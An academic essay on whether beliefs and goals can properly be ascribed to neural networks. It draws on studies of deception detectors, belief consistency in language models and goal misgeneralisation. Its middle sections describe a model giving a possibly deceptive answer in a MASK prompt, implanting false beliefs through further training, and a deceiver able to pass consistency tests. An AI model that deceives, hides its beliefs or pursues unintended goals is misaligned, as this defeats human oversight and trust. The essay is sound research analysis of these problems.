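Rules for choosing between candidate explanations don't help if nobody has thought of the right feature. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, describes a network that Ribeiro and colleagues studied in 2016. It classified pictures as wolves or huskies. In the training set, the wolves generally had snow behind them and the huskies did not. The researchers used LIME, a method for explaining single decisions, and found that the network was relying on the snow.

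"Wolf" and "snow" are separate features that happened to occur together in training, like the cheese and the right-hand end of the corridor, whereas "red" and "scarlet" differ in level of detail. An intervention can separate wolf from snow, for instance by pasting a husky onto a snowy background.

Zerilli treats the finding as an intentional explanation, in which the network believed that snow indicates a wolf, the picture had snow in it, and so the network concluded that the animal was a wolf. Anyone who knows what wolves are can see that this is a bad reason. Zerilli argues that explanations like this are often all that people need to judge whether an automated decision was justified. The explanations must have the structure of an explanation by beliefs and goals, or something close to it, which keeps them short enough to understand. They must also track the system's behaviour well enough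 that people can use them to predict its outputs much better than chance, even on new inputs. They don't have to be faithful to the system's internal calculation.

Zerilli's main argument compares machines with human officials. If a town council bans tall buildings, it can explain that it wished to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary. Citizens can assess those reasons without asking how the councillors' brains produced the decision. Zerilli sees no reason to demand more of a network that does an official's job, since a brain is at least as hard to follow. One can check whether the stated reasons were the real ones by using them to predict later decisions, because the same reasons should produce the same decision again. An explanation may need only a few reasons. Zerilli cites a study by Dressel and Farid of a tool that used 137 variables to assess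 offenders' risk of reoffending. Age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict its results.

He does ask for a deeper explanation in some cases, most clearly when the intentional explanation predicts badly. He also wants one for very simple systems, whose outputs hardly amount to decisions, and for engineers, who need to know how a system works to repair or improve it. In other cases the system's reason is clear but people don't know what to make of it. One system found that patients with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. No one could have learned that from the system's reasons alone. Sometimes nobody can find such a cause, and then it is hard to say whether the decision was justified.

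The snow example gives stronger support to Zerilli's claim about judging decisions than to intentional explanation. The description "It labels snowy pictures as wolves" predicts the same labels without mentioning belief, and Zerilli accepts that explanations of this kind may do just as well. He also concedes that such networks have rather trivial goals, since they aim only to assign a label or a score.

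A harder problem is that an explanation can track behaviour without citing a difference-maker. Zerilli imagines a tool that scores prisoners on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but has no information about race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well. He calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it picks up a real correlation. A regulator looking for unequal outcomes might agree. But a prisoner who wants to appeal needs to know which entries in the file would have changed the score if they had been different, and race is not among them. Premise 1 of the defence requires difference-makers, so tracking behaviour is not enough to support it.

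Zerilli also assumes that machine-learning systems have no ulterior motives and so always act on their beliefs. He imagines, by contrast, a corrupt parole officer who has a private reason to want a prisoner released. Knowing that the officer considers the prisoner dangerous doesn't tell us how he will vote. The assumption is reasonable for a network that labels wolves, and it makes the network's beliefs easy to work out because its goal is already known. It is much less safe for a system that holds conversations and carries out plans.

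### When moving the cheese is not enough

Without that assumption, a defender of the explanation can keep the goal by changing the belief. In the corridor, suppose an experimenter moves the cheese to the agent's left and the agent steps right. This refutes the combined claim that the agent wants the cheese and has correct information about where it is. A defender could still say that the agent wants the cheese but believes it is always at the right-hand end.

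The new explanation predicts a step to the right in all 72 situations. It does so even when the agent is already in cell 9, because stepping into the wall keeps the agent where it believes the cheese is. "It goes right" makes the same predictions. So does "it wants to stay away from the cheese and believes that the cheese is always at the left-hand end", which ascribes the opposite goal.

The underdetermination in training was easier to deal with, because moving the cheese could separate "it wants the cheese" from "it goes right". No position of the cheese can separate "it goes right" from a goal combined with a suitable false belief. What an agent does depends on its goal and its beliefs together, so a change in one can make up for a change in the other. (When beliefs and desires come in degrees, a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief in a similar way.)

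Dennett's rule against ascribing false beliefs without a special explanation doesn't remove the problem, because the cheese was always at the right-hand end during training, which would explain the false belief. A better reply is that "it goes right" is simpler, and adding a belief and a goal explains nothing more. Most people would accept that reply for an agent in nine cells, but it helps less with a chatbot, whose behaviour doesn't fit any rule that short.

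### What a dog wants and what a chatbot wants

The same difficulty arises for researchers who want to build deception detectors, which would warn people when an AI system is trying to mislead them. To test a detector, they need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have suitable examples. The paper defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, so labelling an example requires a claim about what the system believes and wants.

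Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third. With a dog, we can reasonably guess the desire in advance in most situations, because animals want to eat, escape danger, fight and mate. If a dog goes for the food on the table only when its owner has left the room, we can assume it wants the food and conclude that it believes nobody will stop it.

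An observer of a language model starts with only its actions. Smith and colleagues compare saying that the model's goal is to reduce the error that training penalised to saying that every animal's goal is to maximise its genetic fitness, even though animals don't think about genetic fitness. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful, which is some evidence about the chatbots' goals, but training can instil a goal other than the intended one (goal misgeneralisation). The model's beliefs are uncertain too, because they change with the context and because a model may treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a part.

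Smith and colleagues take one example from MASK, a collection of prompts for measuring honesty. The prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified material under the White House and that nobody else knows about a recent incident there. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and it described its own ramrod posture and unwavering expression in the style of a novel. MASK would label the answer dishonest. The model may have believed the story and wanted to deceive the President, or it may have believed that somebody had asked for fiction and wanted to write a good scene. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the story.

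Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept to this under ordinary questioning. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, a request to stop roleplaying almost always led it to give its real identity again. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect as the original wording, which suggests that Gemini wasn't just obeying the prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original wording probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a researcher who called it a lie would be wrong about what the model believed.

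Some uncertainty about beliefs is harmless. Smith and colleagues describe a person who arrives at work and says he left his keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and for most purposes it doesn't matter. The difference between the two readings of the White House scene does matter, because a model that wants to write good fiction would behave differently from one that wants to deceive if given the chance to mislead a real person.

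### Evidence that could fix one of the two

More behaviour of the same kind may not show whether an explanation names the right goals and beliefs. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) describes agents whose motivations and belief systems were chosen by the experimenters, so inferences about them could be checked. When one family of neural networks was used to infer the belief systems from the agents' behaviour, success levelled off at 24%. A network with 5.55 million parameters did worse than one with 1.79 million, so size was not the obstacle. A different method might do better, but different motives can produce the same behaviour. One agent may help another out of altruism, in the hope of a return or to build a coalition. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and derive bounds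 on what its past behaviour can reveal about its behaviour in new environments.

One remedy is to control what the system can know, as McGregor and Chrisley did when they hid the magnetic field from the blob. With a language model, researchers can change one fact in a prompt and see whether its actions change to match. They can also ask the model what it believes and check that its answers stay consistent when the question is reworded. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning may fail if the model is keeping up a lie, which is what a deception detector is meant to detect.

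Researchers can also try to implant a belief by training a model further on documents that treat a false claim as true. Smith and colleagues had hoped that this would solve the problem, but they report a study by Slocum and others in which the method did not always work, especially for implausible claims. Researchers therefore still have to check whether the model acquired the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. For example, other researchers have trained models to believe that a user is of a particular gender but not to reveal that belief, and it still influences how the models respond.

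A language model's actions can provide evidence about its beliefs that its statements don't. In a plain conversation, the model only makes statements, so when two of them contradict each other, it is unclear which one it believes. An agent that can run programs might report that a piece of code works and then keep repairing it, and the repairs would be evidence that it doesn't believe its report.

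Researchers can also use evidence from inside the network to estimate beliefs without relying on the choices those beliefs are supposed to explain. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies an agent that moves around a grid described in text. It estimates the agent's beliefs from its explicit reports and from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. It estimates preferences by looking for rewards that would make sense of the agent's choices. This makes it possible to find choices that don't fit the beliefs. It also treats the step from beliefs and preferences to action as a separate component. That step is taken for granted in the dog example, but an agent could know where the exit is, want to reach it and still turn the wrong way.

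In the corridor, a second task could test for the false belief. Suppose the trainers add a lamp. When the lamp is off, the network earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and when it is on, for keeping away from it. During this training the cheese is always at the right-hand end, so the network learns to step right with the lamp off and left with it on. The trainers then move the cheese to the left-hand end and retrain the network with the lamp off until it always steps left. They then put the agent in the middle, return the cheese to the right-hand end and switch the lamp on. The network will step left, as it did before, if it has a separate habit for each task or if it goes by the true position of the cheese. But if both tasks depend on a stored belief that the cheese is now at the left-hand end, it will step right to avoid that end, and so move towards the cheese.

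## Testing an ascribed belief on decisions it was not fitted to

Different combinations of goal and belief can explain the same choice, so one way to test an ascribed belief is to fix the goal and see whether a single belief accounts for many different choices. Smolin and Wilder do this with language models. They tell a model what to aim for, infer its belief from some of its answers, and use that belief to predict answers they have set aside, so the ascription fails if the predictions are wrong.

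### Sixteen answers about one player

In the party game Werewolf, some players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. The model reads the transcript of a game as one of the other players would see it, and is not told whether one player, Jamie, is a werewolf. Smolin and Wilder ask the model sixteen questions about Jamie, each in a prompt that contains the whole transcript.

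Three of the questions ask how likely it is that Jamie is a werewolf. The model answers one with a number between 0 and 1, one with a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing among five ranges. A fourth question asks whether it would vote to eliminate Jamie if this were the last vote of the game. The other twelve also require a decision but state the stakes. Four give a threshold, such as "vote against Jamie if the probability is at least 20%", four offer a bet, and four specify how much worse it is to spare a werewolf than to eliminate an innocent player.

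The three framings are matched to give the same threshold for acting. Suppose a bet wins 2 points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability that Jamie is a werewolf is p, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. If sparing a werewolf is twice as bad as eliminating an innocent player, voting against Jamie is also the better choice when p is above one third. Someone who cares only about the expected result should therefore treat both questions like an instruction to act when p is above one third. The remaining versions correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

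Smolin and Wilder repeat this in two other domains, each with 500 cases. In one, the model reads details such as a patient's age and blood-pressure history, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the other, it reads the materials of a social-science experiment and forecasts whether the average response was higher in condition A than in condition B. The nine models range from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose decision thresholds they plot.

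The hypothesis is that a single number, z, underlies all sixteen answers to a case, where z is the model's degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Once z is fixed, the answers should be independent of one another. Because z describes what the model believes, whether or not it is true, a mistaken belief tests the hypothesis as well as a correct one. A model that wrongly suspects Jamie should give that suspicion a high probability, vote against Jamie and take the bet.

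### Why the link to action must be narrow

A single real number can store any amount of information, so allowing only one number per case does not by itself limit what can be fitted. If the model's first three answers are yes, no and yes, we can write z in binary as 0.101... and use each digit as the answer to one decision. Thirteen digits would then reproduce all thirteen decisions, even if the model had made them at random. Calling z a belief would explain no more than ascribing wants to the lectern in Dennett's example.

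Desires can be fitted to behaviour in the same way. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose preferences can depend on every detail of a case. Anyone could then explain its behaviour without mentioning belief, by saying that in each case it wanted to do exactly what it did. They therefore let the value of an action depend only on the action and the true state, such as whether the patient is ill.

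They derive two conditions that a belief must meet if it is to explain the choices of a roughly rational agent. First, the belief must contain all the information about the unknown that the agent uses in choosing. Second, as the belief gets stronger, choices must shift towards the actions that are worth more if the event is real. With two actions, this means the probability of acting can't fall as the belief rises. The digit trick breaks the second condition, because a steady increase in z would switch most decisions on and off many times.

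Smolin and Wilder build the second condition into a simple formula. When they want to predict decisions in a framing or domain that the formula was not fitted to, it is:

logit(probability of acting) = a + b × [logit(z) − logit(t)]

Here t is the threshold implied by the instructions, and the logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. The slope b measures how sharply choices change around the threshold, and the offset a measures a general readiness to act.

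Suppose z is 0.6, the threshold is one third, the slope is 2 and the offset is 0. A belief of 0.6 has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the threshold has odds of 0.5. The first is three times the second, so the logits differ by ln 3, about 1.10. Multiplying by the slope gives 2.20, or ln 9, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The model should therefore vote against Jamie with probability 0.9. The same calculation gives a probability of 0.2 when z is 0.2, and 0.5 when z is one third.

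### How good the predictions were

Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on about four fifths of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest. In the ordinary test, each question had its own slope and offset. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

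Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions in two ways. *Concordance* is how often the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. *R-squared* is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. The most capable models had concordances between 0.8 and 0.95 and R-squared values between 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores generally rose with overall capability. The weaker models' decisions tended to follow z loosely, while the strongest models' decisions came closer to switching at a threshold. Some of the weaker models' scores rest on fewer cases, because Smolin and Wilder dropped any case with an unreadable answer. This removed more than a third of the Werewolf games for Llama 3.1 70B.

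In the ordinary test, the observer learns in advance how the model treats each kind of question. Smolin and Wilder's harder tests are *zero-shot*, meaning that the formula is fitted without any examples of the kind of decision it must predict. They fitted it to two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with domains, and then changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 throughout, and R-squared was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. These scores are not directly comparable with the ordinary ones, because they cover only decisions with stated stakes and the observer inferred z from other decisions. For weaker models, predictions were significantly less accurate than in the ordinary test. Results were similar when the observer had only the likelihood answers, except that R-squared was lower when Werewolf was the new domain.

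These results bear most directly on how far an explanation generalises. For the strongest models, a rule learned from kidney patients and survey experiments also predicts votes in Werewolf. Changing the stakes in a prompt is a testing intervention in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because the explanation predicts that the decision will change when the threshold passes the model's degree of belief.

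Smolin and Wilder also tried two more flexible versions of the formula. One used two hidden numbers per case instead of one, and the other replaced the straight line with a curve that could still only rise. Neither predicted detectably better for any of the nine models in any domain. This is some evidence that the simple version leaves out little, though a second number was unlikely to help because all sixteen questions were about the same unknown.

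For the best models, the single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance above chance that all the other answers gave together. Weaker models were less consistent across framings, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model may still have a degree of belief behind both its stated probability and its choices, but express it on a different scale in each. A model that reports 60% and then refuses a bet at two to one may therefore only seem to contradict itself.

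### From prediction to belief

Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting how highly capable models behave in settings like these. For an interpretationist, having a belief is mostly a matter of being predictable in this way. But the experiment covers only a small part of what people mean when they say a model believes something.

Every unknown in the experiment has two possible states, and every decision is a single step. Smolin and Wilder accept this limit to make the test precise, and leave longer tasks to future work. A more serious limit is that the prompt sets the stakes in twelve of the thirteen decisions, through instructions about when to act or what counts as a good result. The experiment therefore supports "it believes that Jamie is probably a werewolf" much better than "it wants to catch werewolves", because a model could pass by serving whatever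 goal the prompt assigned.

Fixing the stakes doesn't completely separate belief from preference either. If we doubled the odds of every belief in the formula and lowered the offset to compensate, every predicted decision would stay the same, so decisions alone can't distinguish a suspicious model from one that is quick to act. Smolin and Wilder separate the two by assuming that the probability the model reports equals z on average. If a model habitually understated its suspicions, they would underestimate the strength of its beliefs and overestimate its readiness to act. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own tests. They describe passing as "closer to failing to falsify" a reported belief than to proving it, and say that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

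Consistent answers might also come from something much simpler than belief. If all of a model's answers about kidney disease just followed the patient's age, one number per patient would predict them well. Smolin and Wilder's best reply is that their formula carries over to new domains, which an ordinary predictor trained on patients could not do. This doesn't show that the model weighs the evidence sensibly, since z could reflect a different crude cue in each domain. But a model that estimates risk from age alone, then acts on that estimate at any given threshold, still behaves as if it has a belief, though a poorly founded one.

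It is harder to rule out that the model estimates a probability afresh in each reply and applies the instructions to it, carrying nothing over from one reply to the next. It could do this because every prompt contains the full case and asks for reasoning before the answer. An interpretationist can accept this and still ascribe the belief, because people also count as believing many things they have never thought about but would work out if asked. A representationalist will want to know whether the replies share an internal state, which the answers can't show.

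### Beliefs that don't add up

Other researchers have found that language models give incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave fifteen models a stock's past 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that a later return would fall in a given range. In one unusually bad case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% for the two combined, which should have been their sum, 78.33%. Someone betting at these odds could buy a bet that pays one dollar on each range, sell one on the combination, and make about three cents whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a *Dutch book*, and one exists only if the probabilities are incoherent.

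The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks, such as a user's note that a phone battery was at 70%, could also make it less coherent. 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, so chance variation was not the main cause. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all fourteen ranges in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

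Smolin and Wilder answer this kind of evidence by saying that people's probabilities are incoherent too, and that turning a vague belief into an exact number is bound to introduce errors. That is fair for small discrepancies, but it does less to explain why a remark about a phone battery should matter. Someone could say that the remark changed the model's belief, but then the belief inferred before the remark would no longer predict what the model does after it, and the ascription would cover fewer of the model's decisions.

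The sixteen questions also give a model few chances to be incoherent. Smolin and Wilder print part of a game in which seven players remain, two of them werewolves. The model sees the game from the position of the doctor, who knows he isn't a werewolf, so its probabilities that each of the other six is a werewolf should add up to 2. A model could give each of them 0.6, for a total of 3.6, and still answer every question about Jamie consistently.

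Newer models do better on one such test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of a news source, and asked related questions in separate conversations. Suppose a model says there is a 70% chance that the source is careful, and that the source's latest report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if not. The model should then say the report is 75% likely to be true (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4). On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of the figure their other answers implied.

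Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording and scattered around zero, while Gemini's often persisted whichever wording he used. Smolin and Wilder's approach treats each answer as a noisy measurement of one belief, so it can easily handle errors that scatter around zero, but averaging more answers does not reduce errors that persist across wordings.

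None of this refutes the claim that beliefs predict decisions, because an agent can act consistently on probabilities that don't add up. Yamin and colleagues found that models which did well on their tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on a test of coherence. Evidence about the link between belief and action is more relevant, and some of it is unfavourable. In four medical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues asked four models or versions of a model for a probability and, separately, for a decision. In all sixteen combinations of model and task, the decision carried some information about the patient's true condition that the reported probability lacked. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the true condition by only about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, the strongest model, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout. When Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief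 from all sixteen answers instead of using the reported probability, they also found that the capable models' decisions carried only a little information that the belief lacked.

A larger gap appears when a model has to work out for itself what its belief implies. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open-weight models play games against opponents whose strategies or cards the models couldn't see. They used "belief" to mean the best estimate of the hidden facts that a simple statistical tool could read from a model's activations, and noted that philosophers may use the word differently. Acting optimally on those estimates would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games.

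Two differences may explain why the models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment seem so much more consistent. Smolin and Wilder told the models how to act on a given probability or what each mistake would cost, whereas a player has to work out the best move from the rules. They also asked for reasoning first, while the prompt in the simplest game required a one-letter reply. Reasoning made a large difference in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, where Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models measurements from invented proteins and asked how likely each of eight types was. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon differed widely from those given by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence. With reasoning, recent models matched them almost exactly in the simpler version of the task.

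### Whose belief it is

If a model's answer depends on its reasoning, two runs of the model on the same case could end with different beliefs. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the unknown, without asking for a number. They then had it continue from each piece five times and give a probability. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case.

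They then asked all sixteen questions after each of twenty pieces of reasoning per case. Beliefs inferred from answers that followed one piece of reasoning predicted answers that followed another with some success, so runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when all the answers followed the same piece. Comparing answers across pieces of reasoning is also the closest the study comes to intervening on the belief, since the case stays fixed and only the reasoning changes.

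"The model believes that Jamie is a werewolf" could therefore be a claim about the trained network, which is the same in every conversation, or about one *instance*, meaning the network together with the text it has processed so far. A belief held by the network should predict its answers in new conversations, but one that an instance reached by reasoning may predict only its later answers in the same conversation.

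Filbry and colleagues found a related difference when they asked three models to forecast real events and checked the forecasts against the basic rules of probability. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most models broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. Filbry and colleagues suggest that separate conversations have no lasting representation in common. Potash's best models did stay consistent across conversations, but his prompts, like Smolin and Wilder's, contained all the evidence, so each conversation could reach the same answer independently. Forecasts of real events rely much more on what the network learned in training.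 For these forecasts, the case for a belief held by the network as a whole is weaker, at least for the models that Filbry and colleagues tested.

A belief might also belong to something between the network and the instance. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things associated with a language model, if any, is a mind. Of the three views they consider strongest, one picks out the instance and the other two pick out a persona, roughly a character that the model takes on, either within one instance or at the level of the model. When Gemini answered as Qwen, for example, the belief "I am Qwen" may have belonged to the persona. Smolin and Wilder didn't vary the persona, but a researcher could use their method to do so by giving one model two characters, inferring a belief from the first character's answers, and testing how well it predicts the second character's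 decisions.

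## Testing an ascribed goal in environments the network was not trained in

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the prompt supplied the goal, so their results do not show which goals, if any, a network acquires in training. An ascribed goal would be most useful in circumstances where nobody has yet observed the network's behaviour, but the evidence for the goal is also weakest there.

People who worry about AI often predict that a system will do something harmful that it has never done before, because it will be pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose that "it pursues a goal" just means, roughly as Dennett holds, that the intentional strategy reliably predicts its behaviour. Then the goal explains much less than it seemed to, because the strategy has worked only in the circumstances people have observed, none of which included the harm. That success is not by itself a reason to expect the strategy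 to work in very different circumstances. Anyone who predicts the harm needs other support, such as facts about how the network works inside, trends across earlier systems, or knowledge of which solutions training tends to favour.

One reply is to require that an ascribed goal also predict behaviour in new circumstances, as Lederman and Mahowald's version of interpretationism already does. To find a goal that meets this requirement, we would need further assumptions about the network and its training. On this reply, those assumptions explain why the ascribed goal predicts behaviour in new circumstances, but the intentional strategy still defines what it is to have a goal.

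This preserves the definition, but if having a goal depends partly on what the network would do in circumstances that never arose, then good predictions in familiar circumstances are only partial evidence that it has one. This doubt applies as much to the agent in the corridor, whose eight observed steps to the right were consistent with a desire for cheese, as it does to predictions of disaster.

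### Running past the coin

In the standard example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters then put it somewhere else, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they often went past the coin to the end of the level.

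Langosco and colleagues, and another group in the same year, used the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent stays competent in new circumstances but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers intended. Paul Christiano had already distinguished two ways for a trained system to fail in an unfamiliar situation in 2018. It may stop behaving capably, or it may capably pursue an objective nobody wanted.

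The CoinRun agents' success in training and their failure afterwards both fit the explanation that they want to reach the end of the level. The same behaviour also fits an explanation that mentions no goal, which is that the agents keep going right and jump over whatever is in the way. An experimenter could test which explanation is better by building levels that end on the left.

### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

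When an agent misses its target in a new environment, we need a way to tell whether it was pursuing a different goal or just couldn't find its way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which lay in the top left corner in most training mazes. In those mazes, a mouse whose only goal was to reach the corner would have earned just as much reward.

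The experimenters scored the mouse on reaching the cheese and on reaching the corner. After standard training with few mazes that had the cheese elsewhere, the mouse did well when the cheese was in the corner but often missed it when it wasn't. In those mazes it still scored highly on reaching the corner, although training had never rewarded reaching the corner itself. This suggests that the mouse could still navigate but went to the wrong place, because a mouse that had lost the ability to navigate would have done badly on both scores.

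The method can identify an unintended goal only if somebody thinks to test for it. If the mouse had learned to head for long corridors, it would have scored badly on reaching both the cheese and the corner, and an observer with only those two scores would have called it incompetent.

A high score in training is also weaker evidence about goals than it looks. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 100 and the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their experiments, standard training kept producing the wrong behaviour until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of mazes. In a second game,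 the cheese usually lay on a dish and the mouse could learn to look for the dish instead. There, separating the two in 1% of cases was enough to prevent the problem. They report that Langosco and colleagues had prevented it in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of levels. There seems to be no single proportion that works for every game.

To remedy this, they choose training mazes by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's score. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere. A program that searches for high regret will therefore collect mazes that separate the two goals, even if the wrong goal hasn't been specified. In the corner game, every version of the method they tried trained the mouse to go to the cheese when only 1% of the mazes in the original supply separated the two goals.

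The remedy did not always work. In a third game, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and training levels had many more chests than keys. One version of the remedy did worse than standard training in this game. It estimated the best possible score from the scores the agent had already achieved, and the agent was unlikely to do well by luck in levels with few chests.

When deciding which goal to ascribe to the mouse, a search for mazes where it fails to reach the cheese is more useful than a high average score. If a program has searched for such mazes, and training has then corrected the failures, the claim that the mouse wants the cheese has survived attempts to refute it. A high average over mazes with the cheese in the corner doesn't test the claim this way, because a mouse that simply heads for the corner would score just as well.

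In another test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues isolated the effect of the cheese's position by moving only the cheese and keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed. With better training methods, or more training mazes in which the cheese was away from the corner, the mouse reached the cheese in a larger share of positions. Some agents reached it in some positions but not in others. Neither "it wants the cheese" nor "it wants the corner" is true of such an agent in every maze, so an accurate explanation would have to include the positions in which it reaches the cheese.

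### What the training history predicts

Even if the objection to intentional explanation holds, knowing how a network was trained might justify a prediction about new circumstances. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to provide such knowledge by systematically varying the training and recording what the agents then pursued.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through mazes of 8 by 8 cells, rewarding them for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Another 96 trained on one object and then on a red or black one, with 3 million steps of training for each object. Brown and Young then put each of the 108 agents in mazes that held two objects. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape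 that had not appeared in training, which made 276 pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps.

Training had never required an agent to choose between two rewarded objects, so its choices might have been inconsistent. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores. If an agent picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, it should pick A over C at 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This is good evidence that most of the choices express stable preferences.

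An agent's preferences depended on more than the last object it had trained on. Shape usually counted for more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for other crosses, though one trained on a red diamond mostly went for other red things. Early goals also persisted, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two training objects shared a feature, that feature could block the agent from learning to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, and acquired much less interest in crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Psychologists have found a similar effect in conditioning experiments, where an animal that has already learned to rely on one signal learns little about a second signal presented with it.

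Brown and Young then predicted the preferences from the training history. Their method gives each colour and shape a value and simulates how training would change it. Each stage of training raises the value of the rewarded object. The increase goes mainly to the features that the network learns most readily, and some goes to other features. These effects depend on 57 fitted parameters, which are the same for every agent. With these parameters, an agent that began with no preferences and trained on a red cross would value a blue cross about 63% as much as the red one, and a red ring about 25% as much.

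For this part of the study, Brown and Young added agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298. The method correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% excluding "neither object" outcomes. They had fitted the 57 numbers to these same agents, which would tend to make the method look more accurate than it is. But when they predicted the behaviour of agents whose training histories they had held back, the average error was almost the same, and less than half that of random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training got 77.28% of pairs right instead of 87.71%. Ignoring the order of the stages made hardly any difference (87.10%), so the order effects, though real, explain little of the overall variation.

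This is the kind of further support the objection asked for. Someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict that it will probably go for a green cross before a red ring, and can give a reason that doesn't depend on having watched it choose. But the circumstances are not very new, because only the objects change, while the mazes, the moves and the agent's view stay as they were in training. Brown and Young also used one network design and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. They think the weight the agents give to shape comes from the type of network, so another type might generalise differently after the same training.

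### Five types of patient

Brown and Young could compare hundreds of agents with known histories, but an observer of a deployed system may have only its behaviour as evidence. Bellot and colleagues work out what such an observer could predict under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent behaves as if it has a causal model of the world and always picks the best decision according to that model, and that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment.

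They show with a small medical example that this may not be enough. An AI chooses between treatments A and B for five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. Two types have good blood pressure, and B cures both while A cures only one. The other three have poor blood pressure, and A and B each cure one. The AI then moves to a clinic where every patient takes another drug that gives them good blood pressure. We want to know which treatment it will choose there.

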